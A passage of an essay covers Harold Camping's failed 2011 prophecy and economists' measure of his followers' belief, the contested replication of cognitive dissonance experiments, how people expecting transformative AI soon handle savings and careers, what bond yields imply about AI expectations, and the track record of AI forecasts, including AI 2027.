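where v is the later sum, p is the probability the person gives to the world carrying on as normal, and δ (delta) is how much a dollar in four weeks is worth today to someone who is sure of being around to spend it. If patience were not an issue, so that δ was 1, somebody who gave the prophecy a 50% chance would want $10 later to make up for losing $5 now. Somebody who gave it 80% would want $25.

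The Adventists supply the value of δ. They did not expect anything to happen on May 21, so their typical answer of $7 should reflect only impatience and the nuisance of keeping a cheque for a month. That makes δ equal to 5/7, or about 0.71, which is in line with other studies. For a follower who would not accept less than $500,

p = 5 ÷ (0.71 × 500) ≈ 0.014

So the follower gave the world about a 1.4% chance of carrying on, which means at least a 98.6% chance that the prophecy was true. The second figure could be higher because the amounts on the balls went up only to $500, and someone who turned that down might have turned down $5,000 too. Even the follower who would wait for $200 gave the prophecy a 96.5% chance.

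The estimate hardly depends on the assumption that both groups were equally patient and trusting. Even if the followers had thought the economists had only a 50% chance of honouring the cheque, their implied belief in the prophecy would still be above 97%. Without any belief in the prophecy, they would have refused only if they valued a dollar in four weeks at about one cent now.

Some followers may have been making a statement of faith, which is harder to rule out. Ticking "I prefer $5 today" may have felt like a small act of loyalty to God, even to someone with doubts. The choices were private, so followers had no reason to try to impress other believers, but they may still have wanted to impress God. This matters because the sums were small. University ethics rules prevented the economists from offering amounts large enough to seem coercive, so nobody knows how many followers would have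 turned down $500,000.

### Why a higher price made no difference

The economists tested whether belief would weaken if it cost more. For some volunteers, the choice counted if one coin came up heads, a 50% chance. For the others, it counted only if four coins all came up heads, about a 6% chance.

A sceptic who reached the draw and was willing to accept any amount above $5 would receive about $79 on average, so refusing every amount would cost that person about $74. Because the draw depended on coin tosses, the average loss from refusing was less than $5 in the cheap version and about $37 in the expensive one. The followers' answers did not differ measurably between the two versions.

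Augenblick and colleagues had expected that they might, because they thought of faith as partly a choice. They built on Blaise Pascal's argument that believing in God is a good bet, since believers gain a great deal if they are right and lose little if they are wrong. In their version, only people who believe completely get the heavenly reward, so people either talk themselves into complete belief or keep their original estimate. Those who believe completely then save too little, and raising the cost of doing so should turn a few waverers back into sceptics.

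Perhaps nobody at Camping's Bible study was wavering two weeks before the predicted end of the world. Or, with only 23 people split between the two versions, the economists could easily have missed one or two who were. They admit both possibilities, and add that people may need longer than an afternoon to respond to a new incentive. They still conclude that the followers had a "demand for beliefs". The choices show that the followers believed, or at least acted as if they did, but not that they chose to believe because of the reward. If a belief does not respond to incentives, it is hard to tell apart from one that nobody chose.

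The two groups' answers barely overlapped, so the small sample matters less for the main result than who was in it. About half the people who read the consent form declined to take part, some because the task seemed like gambling or like working on the Sabbath. They may have been among the strictest believers. But anyone who went to hear Camping in person that month was probably far more committed than the average listener, so the result is weak evidence about radio listeners who only half-believed him.

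### Rescheduling within hours

The economists had promised anonymity, so they could not contact the 23 followers after May 21. Instead, they downloaded all 1,538 messages posted to an online forum about the prophecy in the month before the date and the month after it.

Camping had said the Rapture would begin at sunset in New Zealand's time zone and follow the sunset around the world. Two hours after it should have started, the forum's moderator posted a 6,600-word essay arguing that it would come at midnight in Jerusalem instead. Writing that much in two hours means typing 55 words a minute without a break, so the moderator may well have started before the deadline passed. Eight other posts supported the idea over the next few hours. When midnight passed in Jerusalem, someone pointed out that the calculation had ignored daylight saving time, which moved the new deadline an hour later.

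Members went on like this for two days, usually moving the Rapture by less than a day at a time. They stopped around May 23, when Camping announced that judgment had come spiritually. Hiram Edson had explained the Great Disappointment in much the same way in 1844.

Unlike Jensen's followers, they did not have to wait for their leader to explain the failure. But anyone who stopped believing on the evening of May 21 had little reason to post, so the messages show how quickly committed believers can set a new date but can't be used to estimate what share of believers did so.

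### October 21 and Camping's admission

Camping's 2005 book had already named October 21 as the day God would destroy the earth. News reports often say he came up with that date after his May 21 prediction failed. KQED's *Harold Camping Says Oops, My Bad; Full Text of Letter to Followers* (2012) is one example. Camping reinterpreted May 21 and kept the rest of his timetable, which was easier for his followers to accept than a new date would have been.

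Some of them also concluded that the door to salvation had closed on May 21. Religion Dispatches' *A Year After the Non-Apocalypse* explains that this meant they no longer had a duty to warn people, and that they held no public displays before October. Some Millerites had held back from preaching for the same reason after 1844.

Camping had a stroke in the months after May 21. In March 2012 he published a letter calling his claim that the Bible guaranteed the date an "incorrect and sinful statement". He said critics had been right to quote the verse that nobody knows the day or the hour, and that Family Radio had no interest in considering another date. He admitted his error far more plainly and quickly than the Jehovah's Witnesses' leaders admitted theirs about 1975. He still wrote that God had used the mistake to make the whole world aware of the Bible. He asked God for forgiveness and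 thanked his listeners for their support, but did not mention anyone who had given up a job or savings.

### The followers a year later

The reporter for Religion Dispatches got to know about a dozen believers before May 21 and kept in touch with those who were willing. One was an engineer who had spent most of his retirement savings, well over half a million dollars, on full-page newspaper advertisements and a motorhome painted with warnings. As October approached, he would not admit to any doubt and asked how everything the believers had learned could be a lie.

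Another engineer, in his mid-twenties, had left a job he loved at a large company. Before May, he said the date was not even a prediction, because a prediction can fail. Afterwards, he said he had never claimed to be certain. When the reporter read him the transcript of their earlier interview, he seemed genuinely surprised by his own words. Jensen's followers had misremembered their beliefs in the same way, but here there was a recording. People who forget they were certain can't learn from the error, because they don't remember making it.

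After May, a father of three who worked in finance apologised on Facebook to the friends he had tried to convert, but by October he was almost sure again. When that date passed too, he told the reporter, "I think I was part of a cult."

To the reporter, people with less at stake seemed to tend to give up and return to normal life, while those who had risked almost everything looked for ways to hold on. Cognitive dissonance theory predicts this pattern, but a dozen people are too few to establish it, and at least one of them does not fit. A young musician had quit his job, given up music and put his life on hold for four years, and had lost several friendships over it. A year later he had lost most of his faith and had not opened his Bible for months.

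Even with many interviews, it would be hard to tell whether sacrifice makes people hold on to a belief after a prophecy fails. People who give up the most before the date are presumably also the most convinced, so if they hold on longer afterwards, their conviction may be the reason. Experimenters can avoid this problem by deciding at random who makes a commitment. It would be unethical to assign people to make sacrifices as large as selling their houses, so psychologists have used much smaller commitments.

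### Writing an essay against your own view

In the most common method, called induced compliance, a psychologist gets people to do something that conflicts with their opinion, then checks whether the opinion has changed to match. In a famous early experiment in 1959, Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a very dull task was enjoyable. Those who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who got $20 did, supposedly because they could not tell themselves they had lied for the money.

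Later psychologists mostly asked people to write an essay instead of telling a lie, and varied how free they felt to refuse instead of how much they were paid. For example, they might ask students who oppose higher tuition fees to write arguments for raising them, telling some that they are free to refuse and others simply to start. Students who agreed freely can't blame the psychologist for what they wrote, as the others can, so according to the theory they should feel more dissonance and become more favorable to higher fees.

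Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran this experiment on a far larger scale than anyone had before. They based it on a 1983 experiment that had only ten people in each group and found an enormous effect. Thirty-nine laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students, of whom 3,822 remained after exclusions. The team fixed its methods and main analyses, and independent experts approved them, before any data came in.

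In most laboratories the students read that their university was considering a large increase in fees. A committee supposedly had enough arguments against it and now wanted arguments in favour. Students in the free-choice group heard that taking part was up to them, said whether they were willing, and signed a form. Those in the no-choice group were told to begin. A third group, also given a free choice, suggested other topics for the university to look into. All three groups had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs, and then rated their support for the increase from 1 to 9. Most students had also rated it at least a week earlier.

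| Group | How free they felt to refuse (1 to 9) | Support after writing (1 to 9) | Change since the earlier survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the increase, free choice | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued for the increase, no choice | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Wrote about other topics, free choice | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

The students noticed whether they had a choice, but it made no difference to their opinions. Those who argued for the increase moved about half a point further towards it than those who wrote about something else, though they remained firmly opposed.

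Dissonance might explain that half point. Students who had argued against their own view reported feeling more uncomfortable and conflicted than those who had not. If discomfort was changing their minds, one might expect the most uncomfortable students to change most, but among those with a free choice, the students who felt worse ended up less favourable to the increase. Another possibility is that students persuaded themselves, since someone who spends five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees may come up with a good one. Vaidis and colleagues could not rule this out.

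### The dispute over the replication

Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who defended the theory after the archives cast doubt on the Chicago flood case, also objected to this study. They pointed out that students in the no-choice group rated their freedom near the middle of the scale. These students may have felt free enough to experience dissonance too. If so, the experiment compared two groups in much the same state.

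A reanalysis gives this reasonable objection some support. In *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) compared students by how free they reported feeling instead of by group. Among students who argued for the unwelcome policy, only those who felt free changed their opinions to match what they had argued.

The replication team answered both points. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) found nine earlier studies whose no-choice groups had felt even freer, and whose researchers had still interpreted the results as supporting the theory. Their reply to the reanalysis is stronger. The laboratories randomly assigned students to groups, but not how free they felt. A student with strong views about fees may both resent the task and refuse to change their mind, which would produce the same pattern without any dissonance.

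Critics also suggested that a short warm-up task, pandemic precautions or a nervous experimenter could have spoiled the effect. Sleegers and colleagues replied that if a warm-up task is enough to remove it, dissonance could hardly occur in daily life, where people are nearly always in the middle of something. Each condition that defenders add to save the laboratory effect makes it less likely to appear outside the laboratory, including in large decisions.

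In their 2026 defence of the theory, the Harmon-Joneses asked why anyone would try to replicate the 1983 paper, since only one of its two experiments had found the predicted change. The replication team had chosen the experiment that worked, partly because its design was better than most. If the effect was so unreliable from the start, the objection counts against the textbooks that include it as well as against the replication.

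Small samples also weaken the Harmon-Joneses' appeal to thousands of experiments. Sleegers and colleagues collected 104 studies that used the essay task and varied how much choice participants had. The earlier ones averaged about 17 people per group, and the largest had 70. Reliably detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology requires 86 per group. None of the earlier studies had a plan registered in advance. When studies are this small and journals prefer positive results, the published record can look convincing even if the effect is weak or absent.

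Later work has not settled the question. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a plan to reuse the replication data to test whether self-construal and culture can explain who changes their mind. Another team gave the essay task to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. According to *Reply to Cummins et al* (Lehr, 2025), the model's stated opinion of Vladimir Putin shifted to match the essay it had written, and shifted further when the prompt had let it choose which side to argue. Critics attributed the shift to the essay still being in the text the model was processing. The Harmon-Joneses suggested that the result may be the best proof that people show the effect, since the model must have learned it from people. That is a stretch, because the model's enormous training text included textbook accounts of dissonance. There is also no need to infer how people behave from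 a model, since 3,822 people have done the same task.

### From an essay to a sold house

A student who spends five minutes writing an essay against their own belief loses nothing and can soon forget it. Someone who sells a house because the world is ending acts on a belief, and the conflict comes later, when the world doesn't end. Dissonance theory explains both situations the same way, but the essay task tests only the first. The replication therefore cannot show that losing a house has no effect on belief, though it does remove one reason to be confident that it has an effect.

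The essay task also limits how people can reduce dissonance. FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, an open textbook chapter, notes that researchers have mostly studied one way of doing so, changing an attitude to fit one's behaviour. A student rating a fee increase has few other options, whereas Camping's followers could move the date, reinterpret the event, decide it had been a test, or forget how sure they had been.

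A 1975 laboratory study, which the Harmon-Joneses cite, comes closer to a failed prophecy. The psychologist Daniel Batson gave Christians an article indicating that Jesus was not the son of God. Those who accepted the article as true went on to express stronger belief in his divinity. But Batson could not randomly assign who accepted the article, so those who did may have differed from the others to begin with. They could also change their minds about the article later, whereas Camping's followers could not deny that the predicted day had passed.

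The replication's more dependable finding was that arguing for a position moves people slightly towards it. This may also be the more useful finding outside the laboratory. Camping's keenest followers spent years writing intricate proofs of the date, and they earned a reputation in the group by finding new links between verses. Someone who spends their evenings defending a short AI timeline online may be persuading themselves in the same way, whether or not they have sold anything. But the students started out opposed and wrote for only five minutes, so the experiment can't show how much more confident someone who already agrees would become over several years.

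To find out how selling a house affects belief, researchers would have to measure how strongly people believed beforehand, record what they gave up, and find them again after the predicted date. The economists' test could measure the initial belief, and similar tests using bets and interest rates exist for beliefs about AI. But the economists' test would need larger prizes, because nearly all of Camping's followers chose the most extreme answer available. A follower who had only put a sticker on the car would have looked as certain as one who had sold a house.

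## How people who expect transformative AI soon are living

Most of the evidence about how people with short AI timelines live comes from interviews and online forums, where they choose what to report about themselves. The only evidence involving money comes from a small bet between two people and from the government bond market. Nobody has offered people with short timelines the choice that economists gave Harold Camping's followers, between a little money now and much more after the date he had predicted.

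### What prominent people say they do

In the summer of 2025, Nate Soares told Matteo Wong of *The Atlantic* that he wasn't saving for retirement because he didn't expect the world to be around. In October 2026 he said on the magazine's podcast that his neglected 401(k) dated from his time at Google. Wilkins (2026), in *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement*, reports that Soares puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at over 50%. According to TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026), he expects AI to be indifferent to people rather than hate them, and either to remove them as obstacles or to let them die as machines reshape the planet. He also said, "I don't think it's inevitable."

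An American who leaves a company can no longer pay into its 401(k). Soares has worked on AI safety for 12 years, so his contributions to the Google account would have stopped about 12 years ago whatever he believed. He would have needed another account to keep saving. Not opening one takes less conviction than cashing in a pension, and it probably cost him less than giving up a career at Google to try to prevent the disaster.

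Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave Wong a similar reason. He expected that by the time he could draw on any retirement money, everything would be fully automated, if people were still around.

Elon Musk's only reason for advising people not to save for retirement is that he expects AI to create abundance. *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he expects AI to surpass the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030, and robots eventually to outnumber people. Everyone would then receive a universal "you can have whatever you want" income, and savings would no longer affect how well anyone lived. Musk does worry that people might riot or lose their sense of purpose. But he was advising other people, and he is the richest man in the world, so he won't need retirement savings whatever happens with AI.

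*No Need for Retirement When Utopia Is Around the Corner* (Nielsen, 2026) quotes Daniel Ellsberg's recollection that he and Alain Enthoven, the two youngest members of their department at RAND, both declined to join its pension plan. They were in their late twenties and didn't expect to live long enough to collect. They based this view partly on secret Air Force estimates of Soviet strength, which turned out to exaggerate the number of Soviet missiles enormously. Because they had read the same estimates, their judgments were not independent. The same may be true of Soares and Hendrycks, who belong to a small field whose members read each other's work.

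### What reporters find

*Forbes* reported in August 2025 that Alice Blair, who had entered MIT in 2023, had taken permanent leave for fear of not living to graduate and had become a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety. Another student had left Harvard for an AI safety research group. Their choice was quite different from dropping out to wait for the end, because both left for jobs in the field they cared about, which is an ordinary reason to leave university, and gained experience that would still be useful if AI progressed slowly.

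The resignations of autumn 2026 are also hard to read as evidence of how people plan their own lives. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic that September with a warning, reported by TechSpot, that AI could end the human race. Leaving a well-paid job is good evidence that a person takes the danger seriously. But somebody who expected to die within ten years and thought nothing could be done might as well have kept the job and enjoyed the salary. People who resign in protest presumably think they can still influence what happens.

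Some press stories describe people preparing to survive a disaster. In *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*, Dupré cites a BBC report that AI seems to be making some technology billionaires more nervous about social collapse. One example is an underground space of about 5,000 square feet that Mark Zuckerberg was building in 2023. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao reports that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues they would build a bunker before releasing AGI. No one has shown that they built one.

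Owning a bunker is weak evidence of a person's AI timeline. Michael Mills, who has spent more than a decade studying people who prepare for disasters, told Walker (2026), in *The internet's latest obsession*, that in most cases they are reacting to uncertainty in general. Cold War survivalists often worried about nuclear war, whereas their successors worry about terrorism, climate disasters, wars and new technologies all at once. A shelter also makes sense only to someone who expects a disaster that people in shelters can survive, and Soares does not expect that kind.

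The oddest story is that AI researchers have taken up smoking to signal their belief that AI will cure cancer before cigarettes kill them. Nielsen repeats it from another blog, which linked to a report. A few researchers may smoke for this reason, or say they do. Showing that there are more than a few would take a survey, since jokes like this spread easily without evidence.

Reporters look for striking cases, so they tend to pass over a researcher who expects AGI by 2033 and still pays into a pension every month, just as they tended to pass over a Millerite who brought in the harvest. Headlines can also make a belief sound firmer than it is. The full headline of Wilkins's article describes Soares as "so sure we're all going to die", but the article gives his estimate as over 50% and quotes him saying he doesn't think extinction is inevitable.

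### Forum threads and surveys

People on forums give more detail, and some describe very ordinary lives. Two threads, *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* on the Effective Altruism Forum and *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?* on LessWrong (from about 2022), together contain roughly twenty personal accounts. Two people had opted out of a pension or given up planning for retirement. About four had cut back on saving or worried less about it, and about as many were still saving. Around four were moving into AI safety or redirecting their work towards it, and two or three reported almost no change. These counts are approximate because some commenters fit more than one description and others were vague.

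People with similar expectations often made opposite choices:

| Area | Someone who changed course | Someone who mostly did not |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | Used to aim to save 70% of income, now content with 30% to 50% | Still saves for retirement, but spends more freely |
| Children | Put a second child on hold indefinitely | Intends to have children, though they may not outlive childhood |
| Career | Moving from particle physics to AI safety | Keeps an ordinary job and plans to retire early |
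| Health | Stopped buying supplements meant to slow ageing | As keen on living longer as before |

The parent who put off a second child did so in 2020, when their timeline "collapsed". They wrote that both parents really wanted another child and could already have had one. The parent was also spending two-thirds of their time in San Francisco, away from their partner and child in Boston, and said they would probably have settled in Boston with a 30-year timeline. The person who still intended to have children was a young doctor in India who thought death before 50 more likely than not, but reasoned that a short life could still be worth living. The two disagreed less about AI than about whether it is good to have a child who may die young, which forecasts cannot settle.

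The savings figures also need context, since someone who cuts their savings from 70% of income to 30% has changed their life a good deal but still saves several times as much as a typical American household. Another commenter had made great sacrifices to retire early and now spent more. A shorter timeline brought both people's habits closer to other people's.

Several people described distress. One compared a sharply shorter timeline to a terminal diagnosis, and had sought counselling and taken antidepressants. Another had suffered months of worsening insomnia. The first was still saving for retirement, so pension contributions alone don't show whether someone has been affected.

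Neither thread can show how common these choices are, because a question about how AI timelines have changed your life mainly attracts people whose lives have changed. But when Annapurna asked in November 2026 whether anyone had stopped saving, the first two people to reply had not. One was trying to be more careful with money, and remembered that the year 2000 computer bug had turned out all right because engineers worked hard to fix it. A commenter in another thread, *How has internalising a post-AGI world affected your current*, planned for superintelligence the way they did for their own death or a planetary disaster, whose timing they could not know.

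There appears to be no representative survey of how many people have changed their savings, family plans, careers or health habits because they expect transformative AI. Surveys of attitudes toward AI are common. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park 2026, Pew Research Center) reports that about half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, and that young adults are growing more concerned, including about jobs. But people who worry about AI don't necessarily expect transformative AI soon, and those who do may not have changed how they live.

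National savings figures don't show whether expectations about AI affect how much people save. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Federal Reserve survey in which 55% of American adults had enough set aside for three months of expenses, down from 59% in 2021, and partly blames inflation and weak wage growth for people's difficulty in saving. People who say they stopped saving because of AI may have had little to save, and may give AI as the reason because it is more interesting than not having the money.

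### The bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky

Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect if they win, so when the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky in January 2017, Caplan paid first. He gave $100 to Yudkowsky, who founded the institute that Soares now runs. If AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030, Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation.

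The bet works like a loan that the borrower has to repay only if the world survives. Doubling the money over 13 years amounts to an interest rate of about 5.5% a year above inflation. What it implies about Yudkowsky's beliefs depends on how cheaply he could have borrowed elsewhere. Let *p* be the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 and *r* the real interest rate on an ordinary loan. The bet is worth taking, on purely financial grounds, if

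100 > 200 × (1 − *p*) ÷ (1 + *r*)¹³

At 2% interest, Yudkowsky would need to believe there was at least a 35% chance of the world ending for the bet to be worth taking. At 5% interest, a 6% chance would be enough. Many people pay more than 5% on a credit card, so they could take the same bet without fearing AI at all.

The sum is also small enough that a person might risk $100 for the publicity or the joke. Yudkowsky joked when he made the bet that he wanted to use Caplan's long record of winning bets to help keep the world in existence. Camping's followers were also offered small sums, but their refusals are much harder to explain unless they strongly believed his prophecy.

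The bet is still useful because both men stated publicly, 13 years ahead, what would count as being wrong, so neither can later claim to have meant a different date. But it covers only extinction by 2030, so Yudkowsky could lose and still be right that AI will eventually kill everyone.

### What long-term interest rates imply

Bond markets let investors make a similar bet for far larger sums. In January 2023, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. The "EMH" is the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect what investors know.

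People who expect to be much richer in 2040 have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect to be dead by then also have less reason to save. Either expectation raises interest rates, because fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow.

The simplest textbook version of the relationship is

*r* ≈ ρ + *h* + γ*g*

where *r* is the real interest rate, ρ (rho) is ordinary impatience, and *g* is expected growth in how much each person consumes. The term γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The term *h* is the hazard rate of extinction, which is the probability that it happens in the next year, given that it has not happened yet.

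Suppose impatience is 1%, γ is 1 and growth is 2%. With no risk of extinction, the real rate should be about 3%. If everyone expected growth of 10%, the real rate would be about 11%. If expected growth stayed at 2% but everyone agreed with Soares that there was a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, the hazard rate would be about 6.7% a year, and the real rate would be close to 10%.

Actual rates were far below this. The real yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds was about 1.5% when Chow and colleagues published their argument, and about 2.5% in mid-2025. Investors might have come to expect somewhat more growth, but heavier government borrowing could also explain the rise. At the end of March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet showing up in interest rates, on the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic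 Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

Chow and colleagues offered two explanations for the low rates. Either transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or investors are badly underestimating how soon it will come. Investors who spot such a large mistake would normally correct it by betting that long-term bonds will fall in price. But someone who expects extinction benefits from that bet only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to spend the winnings. Markets may therefore price in the risk of extinction less accurately than the prospect of growth.

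Other economists question whether rates should rise at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". It may let people buy more of the same goods, or it may let them buy things that do not exist yet. Someone who expects a treatment in 2040 that adds 30 years to their life has a strong reason to save for it, however rich they expect to be.

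Who gets rich also matters. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a model by Maresca in which people differ in what they own. Growth jumps from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. In this kind of model, shareholders capture much of the gain, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may expect to consume less. They save more because they fear being left behind. This fits the forum replies from people who were being more careful with money.

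### Bond prices when new models come out

If AI matters to bond investors, bond prices should react to AI news. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi looked at US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

Long-term yields fell, by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and the drop lasted about six weeks. It was concentrated around releases after which the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved earlier. When the forecast moved later, yields changed less, and the change was not statistically significant. So yields moved most after evidence of fast progress, but in the opposite direction from what Chow and colleagues' argument implies.

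Thirty dates are not many, and many other things moved interest rates in those years. To test their result, Andrews and Farboodi compared the real release dates with dates shuffled within the same year, dropped up to three releases at a time, and controlled for economic surprises and other news. The falls in yields around good-news releases remained large, though not always statistically significant. Yields also began to fall before the models came out. That could be because outside testers already had access to some of them, but it makes it harder to be sure the releases caused the fall.

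In the simplest version of Andrews and Farboodi's model, investors would have responded to an average AI release by lowering either their forecast of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or an end to scarcity) by about 0.1 points. Both readings are odd, since a surprisingly capable AI should, if anything, make extreme outcomes seem more likely. Kung and Paron discuss the same puzzle in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. In related work, they suggest that AI progress improves the US government's finances, which makes its debt look safer, so investors accept a lower yield. Investors could also be buying bonds because they are less sure about the future, but Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of that.

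Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but admit that they can't tell from their data what investors expect it to do. The conclusion is reasonable under their definition of transformative AI, which requires only a large and lasting effect on living standards or on the risk of extinction. That definition includes changes smaller than the industrial revolution, so an investor could react to every release on the list and still expect to need a pension in 2060.

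### Why people don't act on what they say

Interest rates can only reflect what investors do, though low rates are usually taken as evidence of what investors believe. Even on forums full of people with short timelines, many keep saving. If people who expect doom or abundance mostly carry on as before, rates could stay low even after much of the public came to agree with them.

Some of those who carry on may doubt their own forecast. Others save out of habit, or because stopping would feel wrong. One commenter on *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?* answered, "Probably not as much as it should." They had stopped worrying about long-term health and about dying from Covid or in a car crash, and were planning a trip to Thailand. But they kept saving for early retirement because the idea of giving up the nest egg made them anxious. They were acting on their timeline only when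 doing so let them worry less. That isn't true of everyone, since the parent who put off a second child made a great personal sacrifice because of a short timeline.

The Indian doctor thought AGI would probably arrive quickly and either fix everything or kill everyone, and that savings would be useless either way. The doctor deliberately hedged against the less likely case of slow progress and long unemployment by saving, trying to emigrate and avoiding training that would take more than ten years. Someone with no fear of AI might have made several of the same choices, so an observer who saw only the doctor's savings could easily have taken the doctor for a sceptic.

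To tell whether people are saving out of doubt, out of habit or as a hedge, researchers would have to ask them what they expect and why they save, then see what they do when circumstances change. A new job would be a good test in countries where workers must enrol themselves in a pension. Someone who has been saving out of habit may never fill in the form, while a deliberate hedger would have a reason to.

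## The record of AI forecasts and how to update when a date passes

The Indian doctor who saves in case AGI comes late is relying on AI forecasts, as is the parent who put off a second child because it might come early. Such forecasts have been wrong in both directions. The first generation of AI researchers expected human-level machines decades too soon, while several forecasters in 2026 decided within months that AI had progressed faster than they had predicted.

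### Early forecasts that came too soon

Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original sources of many old AI predictions and read them in context. Optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took 40.

The mathematician I. J. Good published several dates, which show how his forecast changed. In 1962 he guessed that in 1978 machines would begin designing better machines and set off an explosion of scientific progress. In 1970 he predicted an "ultraintelligent machine" for about 1994, give or take ten years. His estimate of the time remaining had grown from 16 years to 24. If he had only moved the date back by the eight years that had passed, the estimate would have stayed at 16, so he seems to have concluded that the problem was harder than he had thought.

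Some of the best-known predictions were less rash than people remember. Simon wrote in 1960 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but he also listed kinds of work in which people would keep a comparative advantage. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald". Sceptics who cite that quotation to show that AI researchers always overpromise are relying on poor evidence.

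A 1972 survey is a better guide to what the field thought. Of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The 50 years ended in 2022, so the majority, who had expected it by then, were wrong.

Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey until 2005. After about 1973, few experts said human-level AI might arrive in a few decades, partly because the earlier forecasts had failed so plainly. The surviving individual forecasts also come from a narrow set of people. In one collection, about 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, or people one interviewer approached in 2011 and 2012. Many of these people must have influenced each other, so a long list of failed AI forecasts contains fewer independent mistakes than it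 seems to.

### Recent forecasts that progress overtook

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave up on a forecast after seven weeks. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and measures their "time horizon", the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that a model completes about half the time. In January 2026 the longest measured time horizon on software tasks was about five hours. Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40. In February a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours. In March Cotra called the January forecasts "much too conservative" and guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

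So far the January forecast looks like the better of the two. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's newest measurements, in which public models reached up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers. METR had changed the tasks and the year is not quite over, so this isn't a clean test of the forecasts. Still, the February figure had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra had warned readers not to take the 12-hour figure literally. The February result was a reason to revise the forecast, but perhaps too noisy to justify changing it by a factor of four.

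Cotra had also been impressed by AI agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler, each of which would take a person weeks or months. AI turned out to be unusually good at tasks like these, where it can easily check its own results. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* says that its author had expected time horizons on such tasks to be about four times longer than on METR's, but now thinks they are about 20 times longer.

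Forecasters can also overestimate one measure of AI and underestimate another in the same year. In the survey of forecasters that Epoch AI reviewed, the typical respondent expected AI to score 88% on a standard test of fixing software bugs by the end of 2025, but the best model scored 81%. They also underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

### AI 2027 and its authors' revisions

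*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most famous recent forecast, describes a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent, far better than people at almost everything, by the end of that year. The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for this, but their medians were somewhat later, because a forecast can peak in 2027 and still have more than half of its probability spread over the years after that. Many readers mistook 2027 for the date by which the authors expected it to happen.

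According to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview with one of the authors, the scenario's timing was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's own median when the team began writing. He has since revised his forecast several times:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 |
| Early 2026 | Median of late 2029 for an automated coder |
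| April 2026 | Median of mid-2028 for an automated coder |
| August 2026 | 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher more likely than not in 2027 |

The dates in the table are for different milestones, so they don't track a single forecast. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It has a superhuman AI researcher, which is a higher bar, when it would rather keep only its AIs than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. Even so, Kokotajlo's forecast clearly lengthened during 2025 and shortened during 2026. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from AI Futures Project, the group he works with, opens with a reminder that the team had promised to update in both directions.

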